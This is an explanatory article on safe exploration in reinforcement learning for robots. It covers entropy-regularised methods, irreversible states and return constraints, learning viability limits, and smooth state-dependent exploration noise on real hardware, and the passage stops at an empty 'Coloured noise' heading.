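# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: random exploration, physical robots and maximum-entropy methods

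## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what entropy measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that scored well, without anyone showing it the right answer. Researchers have used the method to train robots to walk, fly and handle objects, and to train programs that play Go better than any human.

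On a physical machine, errors can do damage. Safe exploration keeps failures rare or absent during learning, not only afterward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to trial and error: a learner will sometimes try something dangerous because it has not yet learned to avoid it. In a simulator this usually does no harm. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the test environments from the same work, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble parts. At first the arm might flail at random and could strike a person working nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but a barrier is little use for a robot that has to walk among people.

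### State, action, reward and value

A four-legged robot about the size of a dog has to learn to walk across a room. Many times a second, its computer reads the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt of the body. These readings make up the *state*, the robot's situation at one moment. The computer then sends the motors a command, called the *action*, such as a target angle for each joint. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on the state. It is often random, so researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a single number defined by its engineers, such as 1 if the body moved forward and 0 if it did not.

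The standard mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state and the action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Real robots satisfy this assumption only roughly. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a robot's sensors usually do not register wear on its motors and joints, so the same command in what looks like the same state can have a different result a month later.

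One step of reward says little about whether a gait is any good. The quantity that learning tries to maximise is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a robot that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 100. If the robot falls after ten steps and earns nothing more, its return is 9.6. Falling therefore lowers the return even when the fall itself carries no negative reward, but the reduction may be too small to prevent risky behaviour. A headlong lunge that earned 12 a step for ten steps before the fall would have a return of about 115, so an algorithm that maximises return would choose it over walking steadily forever. This is one reason engineers often add a *penalty*, a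 negative reward for a failure.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the robot can expect from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the robot knew the exact Q values for the best possible policy, it could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q value in each state. In practice, it has to estimate these values from experience.

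### Why the robot has to explore

Suppose the robot discovers early on that it can shuffle forward, for an average reward of 0.2 per step. Trotting would earn 1 per step, but the robot stumbles in its first few attempts. If it then always takes the action that looks best, it will keep shuffling and never learn that trotting is better. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to gather information.

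Most algorithms explore by acting randomly, usually in one of three ways. In the simplest, the robot picks any command at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the one it estimates to be best. At 50 commands a second and ε = 0.05, that makes two or three random commands every second. For joint angles, which vary continuously, a more common method is to compute the command that looks best and add a little random noise, so that the robot tries things close to what it would have done anyway. The third way is to use a policy that is itself random. For each state, the policy produces a distribution, typically a centre and a spread for every joint, and the robot draws its command from that distribution. Learning can then adjust the spread as well as the centre, making the spread wide in one state and narrow in another.

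Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, describe the usual ways of making a robot explore as heuristic. Engineers add noise from outside, or start with a very random policy and let learning narrow it. The ordinary objective gives no reason to stay random, because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest return as long as the robot can observe its full state. The task doesn't determine the size or timing of the noise, and noise alone does not rule out commands that would tip the robot over. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that a real system has no separate training environment where it can explore without consequences, so the robot must try every action on its only body.

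### Entropy of actions and entropy of states

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possibilities. For a policy in state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

If the robot steps left or right with equal probability, the entropy is 0.69. If it steps left nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.33, and if it always steps left, the entropy is 0. The maximum entropy rises with the number of possible actions. It is ln n for n equally likely actions, or 1.39 for four. For joint angles, which vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative, so only differences between entropies mean much. Halving the spread of a bell-shaped distribution always lowers its entropy by 0.69.

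This quantity, when calculated for the choice among actions in one state, is called *action entropy*. *State entropy* applies the same formula to the share of time the robot spends in each state, so it measures how evenly the robot spreads its visits. High action entropy does not guarantee high state entropy, or the reverse. A robot in a long corridor that tosses a fair coin to choose the direction of each step has the maximum action entropy, but after 100 steps it will typically be only about ten steps from where it began. A robot on a fixed patrol through twenty rooms, with equal time in each, has an action entropy of 0, but its state entropy over the rooms is 3.0, the maximum for twenty rooms.

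*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) compares two agents in a small simulated world of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. The agents had nine possible moves, including standing still. Each step used a unit of energy, and an agent with no energy left could no longer move. One agent picked its moves uniformly at random, which gives the highest possible action entropy at every moment, and it died before it had covered much of the space. The other followed a policy that maximised total action entropy over its whole future, with no reward for food or anything else. It entered all four rooms, and when its energy ran low it headed for food with hardly any randomness. It gave up some entropy for a few steps to gain much more later, because an agent that cannot move collects no more entropy.

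### Making randomness part of the goal

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts this forward-looking entropy into the objective next to the reward. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The objective is the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times action entropy. The weight α, called the *temperature*, sets how much reward the policy will give up for one more unit of entropy. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten, so a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the most widely used algorithm for continuous actions in this family, maximises an objective of this form.

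The sum over time is essential to the maximum-entropy objective. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this objective with an older technique, Boltzmann exploration, which also makes better-looking actions more likely and keeps some chance for the rest, but randomises only in the present state. Under the maximum-entropy objective, a policy also gains by steering towards states where it can act randomly later.

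The *soft value* is the value of a state with these future bonuses counted in. For a finite set of actions, the case that Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, work with, it is

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/α )

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the soft value of the next state. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), so actions with higher Q are more likely, but every action remains possible. Substituting these probabilities shows that the soft value equals the average Q under the policy plus α times the policy's entropy, which is the form Zhang and colleagues use.

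A state with two actions, one with Q = 1 and the other with Q = 0, makes the role of the temperature visible:

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Soft value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 7.44 |

As the temperature α approaches 0, the formula's result approaches the ordinary maximum of the two Q values. At high temperature, the policy chooses each action with nearly equal probability, and the entropy bonus makes up nearly all of the soft value.

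If α = 1 and every Q is 0, so that no action leads to any reward, a state with four actions has a soft value of ln 4 = 1.39, and a state with one action has a soft value of ln 1 = 0. The two states differ only in how many actions the robot can take, so this objective values options in themselves. Options can even outweigh reward. If the single action had Q = 1, its state would have a value of 1, still less than the 1.39 of the state with four unrewarded actions. At α = 0.5, the single-action state would still have a value of 1, but the four-action state would have a value of only 0.69.

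A legged robot can send its motors much the same commands in every state, but the number that turn out acceptably varies. The soft value of a state with four actions drops from 1.39 when all four have Q = 0 to about 0.0001 when three of them lead to a fall with Q = −10. The entropy bonus thus favours states with many acceptable actions. This is close to the idea of *viable actions*, after which the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely.

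The entropy bonus also depends on what happens after a failure. In the simulated world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a dead agent has only one action, staying put, so its entropy is zero. This is why their agent avoided death without any penalty. A robot lying on its back can still wave its legs and keep earning the bonus. With four actions, α = 1, γ = 0.99 and no reward, choosing among those actions at random forever has a soft value of 139. If the fall ends the attempt, the value is 0. Massiani and colleagues note that cutting off the entropy bonus after a failure acts as a further penalty.

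Some algorithms measure the policy's randomness relative to a reference distribution instead of in absolute terms. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this removes the preference for states with more actions. If the reference is a uniform choice among the available actions, the best possible score is 0 whether a state has four actions or one.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Maximum-entropy methods get much of their credit for improving exploration, which Massiani and colleagues observe is a benefit during learning. How the finished policy behaves is a separate question, and the same distinction applies to safety. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring three things for any algorithm: how well the final policy does the task, how well it meets the safety requirements, and the average safety cost per step over the entire training run. Some methods aim to avoid violations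 throughout, while others, described by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, violate the requirements during training but produce a final policy that meets them.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) is an example of the latter. The researchers held a safety parameter fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration, and accepted that this would lead to some violations. For the final test they adjusted the parameter and had the robot take the mean action of its policy instead of a random draw, and violations fell. Removing randomness after training is common, though it cannot undo the falls that have already happened. A similar method uses the *mode* of a policy, the deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action.

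Cautious training can also produce a dangerous policy. In a two-dimensional navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the comparison methods rarely entered unsafe states during training, so they learned nothing about those states, and the resulting agents frequently crashed once deployed. Caution can also reduce performance. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) tested a safety-minded explorer on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to set positions. It made between 0 and 27 mistakes per training run, but it reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a method without safety measures. Some of the goals lay close to failure, and the safe policy kept the cart away from them. On a simulated drone, the same approach reached almost as many goals as it would have without safety measures, so the loss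 in performance depends heavily on where the goals are.

Totals and averages of unsafe steps during training can hide how long each violation lasted and when it happened. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths with a similar total of unsafe steps. One stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row, while the other stays for no more than three but touches the border more often. They regard the second as less harmful and more informative, since it shows the learner where the border lies. That seems right for overheating or speeding, where harm builds up with time, but less so for a fall, which can do all its damage in one step. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations became much rarer in the later stages of training, so the early stages were worse than the average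 suggests.

### What a failure costs

The damage a fall causes varies widely between robots. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), on a small two-legged robot designed for learning experiments, records 38 falls, some of them on concrete. Two led to hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and after most of the others the robot was walking again within three to five seconds. Larger humanoids are more easily damaged. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a separate controller for a Unitree G1 humanoid, used only to limit the damage once a fall is unavoidable. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) also treats falls as something to train for, since no legged robot can rule them out. Even when nothing breaks, parts wear gradually, and a count of safety incidents would miss this.

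Trial and error also takes human time, which often determines whether an experiment is practical. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) reports that earlier work on a four-legged robot needed more than a hundred manual resets for it to learn to walk on flat ground, while the new system needed none. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot to protect the learning humanoid, detect its failures and reset it, although the present set-up cannot carry a full-size humanoid. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), without the safe policy that its system falls back on, learning would damage the robot and someone would have to put it back in position after each fall.

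Ray and colleagues hold that a robot working with humans should never injure them while exploring. Their formal approach sets a limit on expected total cost, where cost is a separate signal that counts unsafe events. This suits scrapes and bumps, because an engineer can tolerate a few. For injuries to people, the only acceptable limit is zero, and an algorithm that has to learn by trial which actions cause harm cannot guarantee that.

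## States a robot cannot return from

Some failures cost a robot a few seconds, while others end the experiment for good, and most of the theory of exploration leaves out failures of the permanent sort. The classical algorithms steer an agent towards states it has rarely visited, and their designers have proved that an agent exploring this way eventually learns to act well. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that nearly all of these proofs assume an *ergodic* environment, by which they mean one where some policy leads from any state to any other. An agent in such an environment can recover from every mistake, so it can afford to try everything. (More generally, a process is ergodic if one long run has the same statistics as many separate runs. A process that can get stuck for good fails that test too.)

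Physical robots violate the assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state. A helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again, and a rover that has driven into a steep crater may have no way out. A later section describes a simulated ant that is in much the same position when it flips onto its back. These are *irreversible states*, from which no policy leads back to where the robot was. A robot can be in one without being damaged, as the rover in the crater may be.

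*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has eight simulated manipulation domains, with a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how widespread and severe the irreversible states are. The performance of methods designed to learn without resets collapsed as this setting rose. *REVERSAL-BENCH* also tested reversible versions with identical geometry, so harder tasks cannot explain the collapse.

### How rare failures add up

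A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 30,000 steps in ten minutes. Suppose that each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible failure, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all ten minutes is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

so the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. To bring that down to 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 585,000. For an hour of practice it would have to be about 1 in 3.5 million.

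Real failures are not independent. A robot often needs several bad commands in a row to fall, and the risk is higher at some moments, such as landing a jump. Still, if the risk per step stays above some fixed level, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero as the run lengthens. So an exploration method that adds the same amount of noise forever suits a robot only if the noise cannot cause an irreversible failure.

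Exploring less over time does not fully solve the problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally in any environment a computer program could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never be sure that it hasn't missed a rare opportunity. They prove that if the environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Engineers can rule out many for a particular robot, so the result is best read as showing how dangerous exploration is without prior knowledge.

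### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies that keep the robot able to return. They start with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. For example, a rover's belief might assign a probability to each possible height of an unseen patch of ground and change as the rover gets a closer look. The belief can link different places, so the rover can learn about a slope before driving onto it. This matters for safety because a robot that could learn about a cliff only by going over it could not use that knowledge to avoid the fall.

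The second ingredient is an *exploration bonus*, written ξ, which is extra reward for actions that yield information. R-max, a classical algorithm, gives the maximum possible reward as a bonus for any action whose effects are not yet well known. Moldovan and Abbeel's method works with most bonuses of this sort. It looks for an outbound policy and a return policy that solve

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + ξ(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

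subject to Pr( the return policy reaches s₀ from s_T ) ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state and T is a random moment at which someone recalls the robot, perhaps because fuel is running low. The probability averages over both the belief and chance events. The user chooses the *safety level* δ. With δ = 0.98, a helicopter recalled at time T must be able to get home with at least 98% probability. Requiring 100% would usually rule out all exploration, because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the machine.

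Simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the robot does next and how often. Requiring that a way back exist in every possible world is not enough either. If the way back is up in half of the worlds and left in the other half, a robot that doesn't know which world it is in may go the wrong way. Averaging over the possible worlds is also misleading. For example, a rover may face a slope that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the average world, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying always gets out eventually, but the real rover has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

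Being able to return is only one possible requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest others in an earlier workshop paper of the same title. A chemical plant could experiment with its settings as long as expected revenue stays above a minimum. A helicopter could stay within ranges of tilt and speed from which experienced pilots say it would land safely if the controls shut down.

### Why the exact problem is hard

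Deciding whether any policy meets the return requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a classic logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle lists conditions, each naming three statements of which at least one must be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. The map has a row of three gates for each condition, and the robot must pass through one gate in every row to get home. A gate opens only if its statement is true, and the same statement can control gates in several rows. Some possible world contains a way home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safety would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

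The problem is hard because the transition probabilities are unknown. If they were known, a computer could find the best policy efficiently by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. The 2012 method therefore replaces the many possible worlds with a single average one and subtracts a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain. The resulting figure never exceeds the true probability of return, so any policy that passes the new test also meets the original requirement.

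This can make the method too cautious. For example, the rover may be able to climb back over a ledge in 80% of possible worlds. In the average world, it retries until it succeeds, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. Each attempt carries a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 0.4 in total, so the method estimates the chance of return as 0.6 instead of the true 0.8. This doubles the estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.4, and the method will reject some exploration that is acceptable.

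The algorithm first finds the best return policy and estimates its chance of success from every state. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the most bonus while keeping the chance of return above δ. This outbound policy is usually random, and in tests it sometimes wandered without exploring much. Moldovan and Abbeel removed the randomness by always taking the safest of the actions the policy might have chosen.

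### Pits, cliffs and craters

The first experiments used a simulated grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can climb only one level at a time but can drop down any cliff, and it sees only the squares around it. An adapted version of R-max chose the moves that would reveal the most new squares, and it got trapped in low ground. The safe explorer did not drop down a cliff until it had seen enough of the map to know a way back. On randomly generated grids, it uncovered a larger share of the squares than R-max did. The safety constraint improved performance, though an added constraint would normally reduce it, because it kept the agent from getting trapped early.

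The second test simulated a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many descents were irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel ran each explorer for 15,000 steps and measured the information it gained by how much the entropy of its belief about the terrain fell.

| Explorer | Information gained | Planning time per step |
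|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| Return probability at least 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Return probability at least 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Return probability at least 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. A version that required a 98% chance of return in the average world but had no penalty for uncertainty did just as badly. Safe exploration was impossible at a safety level of 1.

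These figures come from a single area and don't show how often a rover would be lost. The safety guarantee can also weaken over a long run, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the rover's current position as home. If each step is certainly reversible, the rover can retrace all of them, but if δ is below 1, the risks of successive plans can accumulate. The discount factor in this test put the average recall time at 1,000 steps. A rover that took the full 2% risk allowed in every 1,000 steps would have about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of avoiding irreversible moves over the whole run. At a safety level of 0.70, the chance would be below 1%. The actual risk was probably lower, since the method overestimates danger, but the explorer that learned most may have done so partly by descending slopes it could not climb back up.

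A rover that moves 20 metres per step can wait several seconds for a plan, but a walking robot that needs a command every 0.02 seconds could not.

### Learning the limits by crossing them

The rover had to discover the terrain, but its engineers had already specified which slopes it could climb. A legged robot often has to learn its own limits, such as how far it can lean before no step can prevent a fall. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) ask how much a robot needs to know about these limits.

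The *viability kernel* is their term for the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. A robot leaning too far to recover may still be upright, but it is already outside the kernel. Inside the kernel, viable actions are those that keep the robot there. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, their model has no chance events, so a list of permitted actions for each state is enough to guarantee safety.

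A robot usually has a controller that proposes an action, and a safety constraint only has to replace bad proposals with the nearest viable action. Suppose the controller proposes a thrust of 0.2, and every thrust below 0.3 leads to failure. The constraint has to exclude thrusts from 0.1 up to 0.3, because they are at least as close to the proposal as 0.3, the nearest viable thrust. It doesn't have to exclude thrusts below 0.1, because 0.3 is closer and the robot would never select them. Massiani and colleagues call the dangerous actions that the constraint must exclude the *critical set*, and prove that excluding them is necessary and sufficient, as long as the constraint still permits the best viable action. A robot can find the critical set by following its controller as closely as its current estimate of the constraint allows.

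They tested this on a toy hovering craft with one state variable and one control. After 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the craft had a policy that was safe for nearly all of the viability kernel. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the control range, although its constraint still excluded 43% of the viable actions. The craft learned its limits partly by failing, which it did four times, most recently in episode 15. Any of those failures could have destroyed a real aircraft.

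The researchers then replaced the controller with one that picked actions uniformly at random. Because this controller could propose any action, the critical set included every dangerous action in every viable state. The craft had to learn the entire boundary, and its final constraint left out only 9% of the viable actions. So besides the risk of individual bad commands, a policy that spreads its choices more evenly requires a robot to know more of the boundary to use it safely.

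Other methods that learn constraints from experience allow similar failures. The hovering craft used a learning algorithm from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), which guarantees safety only once learning is complete, although failures become much rarer before then. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that an algorithm can identify all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps, but this requires some exposure to unsafe events.

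### What a robot must know to avoid every failure

A robot that starts out knowing nothing cannot learn without any failures. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry et al., 2023) makes the same point about physical motion, since wherever the robot starts, some possible dynamics would quickly carry it out of the safe region.

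A modest amount of prior knowledge can make safe learning possible. Ahmadi and colleagues consider linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one, and assume that the unknown matrix lies within a known range. Their algorithm either learns a system with n state variables from at most n safe trials or proves that safe learning is impossible. When it succeeds, it needs no more trials than it would without the safety requirement. However, the experimenter must be able to choose the starting state of each trial, which is much easier with a pendulum on a bench than with a robot mid-stride.

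For more complicated systems, recent methods require a safe starting point and some limit on how unexpectedly the system can behave. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) requires at least one control known to be safe, one known way to reset the system, and dynamics that vary smoothly. Its method gradually widens the set of permitted controls, trying only those that are very likely to stay safe and end where a reset is possible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays safe under all dynamics within that bound. Its algorithm samples several plausible models and accepts only policies that are safe in all of them. It was tested in simulation and on real robotic hardware. The algorithm limits only the *expected* cost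 of an episode, so it can permit occasional unsafe events. The experiments also used far fewer models than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

Outside help can take the place of some prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, and assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. But the bound on its total shortfall relative to the mentor grows as the number of steps raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. For n = 1, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps. For a robot with 30 state variables, it takes 2⁶² times as many, so the guarantee has little practical meaning.

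Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which is always safe in their model. The agent can then learn cautiously near situations where its existing policy is known to work. If every situation it meets is far from those, the best it can do is never act. A walking robot cannot safely do nothing in mid-stride, which is one reason for the fallback controllers discussed later.

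The limit on surprises is hard to justify. Both Brogat-Motte and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues rely on a bound on the RKHS norm, which roughly measures how sharply an unknown function can vary. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines SafeOpt, a related family of algorithms that test settings one at a time, and argues that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they typically know about a machine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that a bound set too low can easily lead to safety violations, while one set too high can leave the algorithm with nothing it is allowed to try. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. However, a robot that has never failed can supply data only from the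 region it has explored, and the bound must also hold outside that region.

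## Random motor commands on real robots

Exploration can wear out a robot even if it never falls. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, studied Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology. Its gears failed faster early in learning than later, when it was refining its gait. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, attributed much of the wear on robots during learning to the way most algorithms generate exploration noise. Their alternative, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), let three real robots learn without a simulator.

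### Fresh noise at every step

The usual method adds a new random number to every motor command, independent of the one before. Suppose a wheeled robot receives 50 velocity commands a second, each with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Successive commands typically differ by 1.4 m/s. To follow that change within 0.02 seconds, the robot would have to accelerate at about 70 m/s², seven times the acceleration of gravity. Few robots can do that, so the motors push hard one way and then the other while the body barely moves.

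The noise also changes sign about 25 times a second. Most gearboxes have backlash, a small gap between meshing teeth, and when the force reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike the other side. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) identify two sources of damage to Leo, falling and fatigue from these impacts.

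For all this wear, the robot explores very little. Each command moves it about 0.02 m in a random direction, forwards or backwards, and most of these movements cancel out. After one second the typical displacement is

0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.14 m

If the robot drew one random velocity and held it for the whole second, it would typically end up 1 m from where it started. Faster control makes the problem worse. If the robot drew 500 new random velocities a second, it would typically end up only 0.045 m away.

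### Noise as a function of the state

Raffin and colleagues built on state-dependent exploration, which Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber published in 2008. Instead of drawing the noise itself, the algorithm draws the weights of a function that calculates the noise from the state. In gSDE, the command to motor j is

aⱼ = μⱼ(s) + Σᵢ θᵢⱼ zᵢ(s)

Here μⱼ(s) is the command the policy would give without noise, and the zᵢ(s) are numbers that describe the state. Each weight θᵢⱼ comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σᵢⱼ. The algorithm keeps the weights for n steps and then draws new ones.

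For example, the numbers describing the state might be the robot's lean and forward speed, and the weights for one hip motor might be 0.3 and −0.1. With a lean of 1 and a speed of 2, the noise is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the robot returns to that state before the next draw of weights, the noise is 0.1 again. The robot therefore tries a slightly different way of walking for a while, instead of shaking as it walks in its usual way.

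Over many draws, the command in a given state has a bell-shaped distribution centred on μⱼ(s), with variance

σ̂ⱼ² = Σᵢ σᵢⱼ² zᵢ(s)²

In the 2008 method, the zᵢ were the state variables, so the noise grew with the number of variables. With σ = 0.1 and 16 variables of size 1, the standard deviation of a command is 0.4, and with 100 variables it is 1. Engineers had to tune σ separately for each robot. Raffin and colleagues instead used the outputs of the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network. The size of the noise then depends on the network's design, and the same method works when the robot's input is a camera image.

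gSDE is easy to use with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC needs the probability of each action to calculate its entropy bonus, and this probability can be computed because the variance is known. SAC can also learn the σᵢⱼ along with the rest of the policy. Ordinary SAC also varies the amount of noise from state to state, but it draws new noise at every step.

The variance does not depend on the interval n, so the action entropy in a state is the same whether the robot redraws its noise at every step or once a minute. A higher temperature α therefore rewards larger noise but not smoother noise.

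### What the redraw interval trades away

gSDE gives fresh noise at every step when n = 1, and works like the 2008 method when n equals the length of an episode (one attempt at the task). A long interval keeps the commands smooth but limits their variety. At 30 commands a second, a five-second attempt uses about 19 different sets of weights if n = 8, but only two or three if n = 64. A short interval brings back the shaking because the command can jump whenever the weights change.

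To measure this trade-off, Raffin and colleagues defined a *continuity cost*, 100 times the average squared change between successive commands, with each change measured as a fraction of the full range. A constant command has a continuity cost of 0, and one that jumps from one limit to the other at every step has a continuity cost of 100. A value of 5 corresponds to a typical change of 22% of the range. They trained SAC on four simulated robots for a million steps, ten times with each kind of noise. The table lists the return of the final policy without noise, then the continuity cost during training.

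| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
| Fresh at every step | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |
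| gSDE, once per episode | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is an older kind of smooth noise, in which each value stays close to the last and drifts back towards zero. It was much smoother than fresh noise but lowered the return on all four robots. With n = 8, gSDE cut the continuity cost by 15% to 33% compared with fresh noise, and its return was higher on three of the four robots. That lead reached two standard errors only on Walker2D, so the evidence that gSDE makes training smoother with little or no loss of return is stronger than the evidence that it improves learning. Raffin and colleagues tuned SAC's settings for gSDE and reused them for the other kinds of noise, which may have favoured gSDE.

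With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training robots in simulation, gSDE beat fresh noise on all four robots, scoring 2,508 against 1,622 on Hopper. But PPO's results depended heavily on the interval n, whereas SAC worked well across a wide range of intervals.

### A neck, a quadruped and a toy car

The main hardware test used the flexible neck of a humanoid robot called David. Four tendons bend the neck, and the policy had to bring the head to a target pose by adjusting the tendon forces 30 times a second. The researchers limited each force to between 10 and 40 newtons. They first tried fresh noise at every step. The tendons rub against their bearings, and the researchers had to stop early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons and would eventually have broken them.

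They then trained two policies for two hours each, one with gSDE and the other with a filter that removed command changes faster than about 2 Hz. They compared both with an existing controller based on a physical model of the neck.

| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Jitter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
| Filtered commands | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
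| Physical model | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

Raffin and colleagues regard the three as equally precise because the errors varied so much along the test path. The policy trained with the filter was clearly more jittery. The comparison includes only one learned policy of each kind, so it is weak evidence about which training method is better, but the damaged tendons are a good reason not to use fresh noise on this robot.

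The second robot, an elastic quadruped called bert, learned to walk in about eight hours of practice spread over several days. A treadmill partly automated the resets. The third, a radio-controlled car, learned to drive round a track from camera images in less than 30 minutes.

The quadruped and the car still failed while learning. An attempt ended when the quadruped fell or left its area, or when the car's safety driver stepped in to prevent a crash. Raffin and colleagues measured smoothness and task performance, but not how often these failures happened. All three robots also received a small reward penalty for abrupt commands, so gSDE was not the only reason their final policies were smooth.

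### Coloured noise

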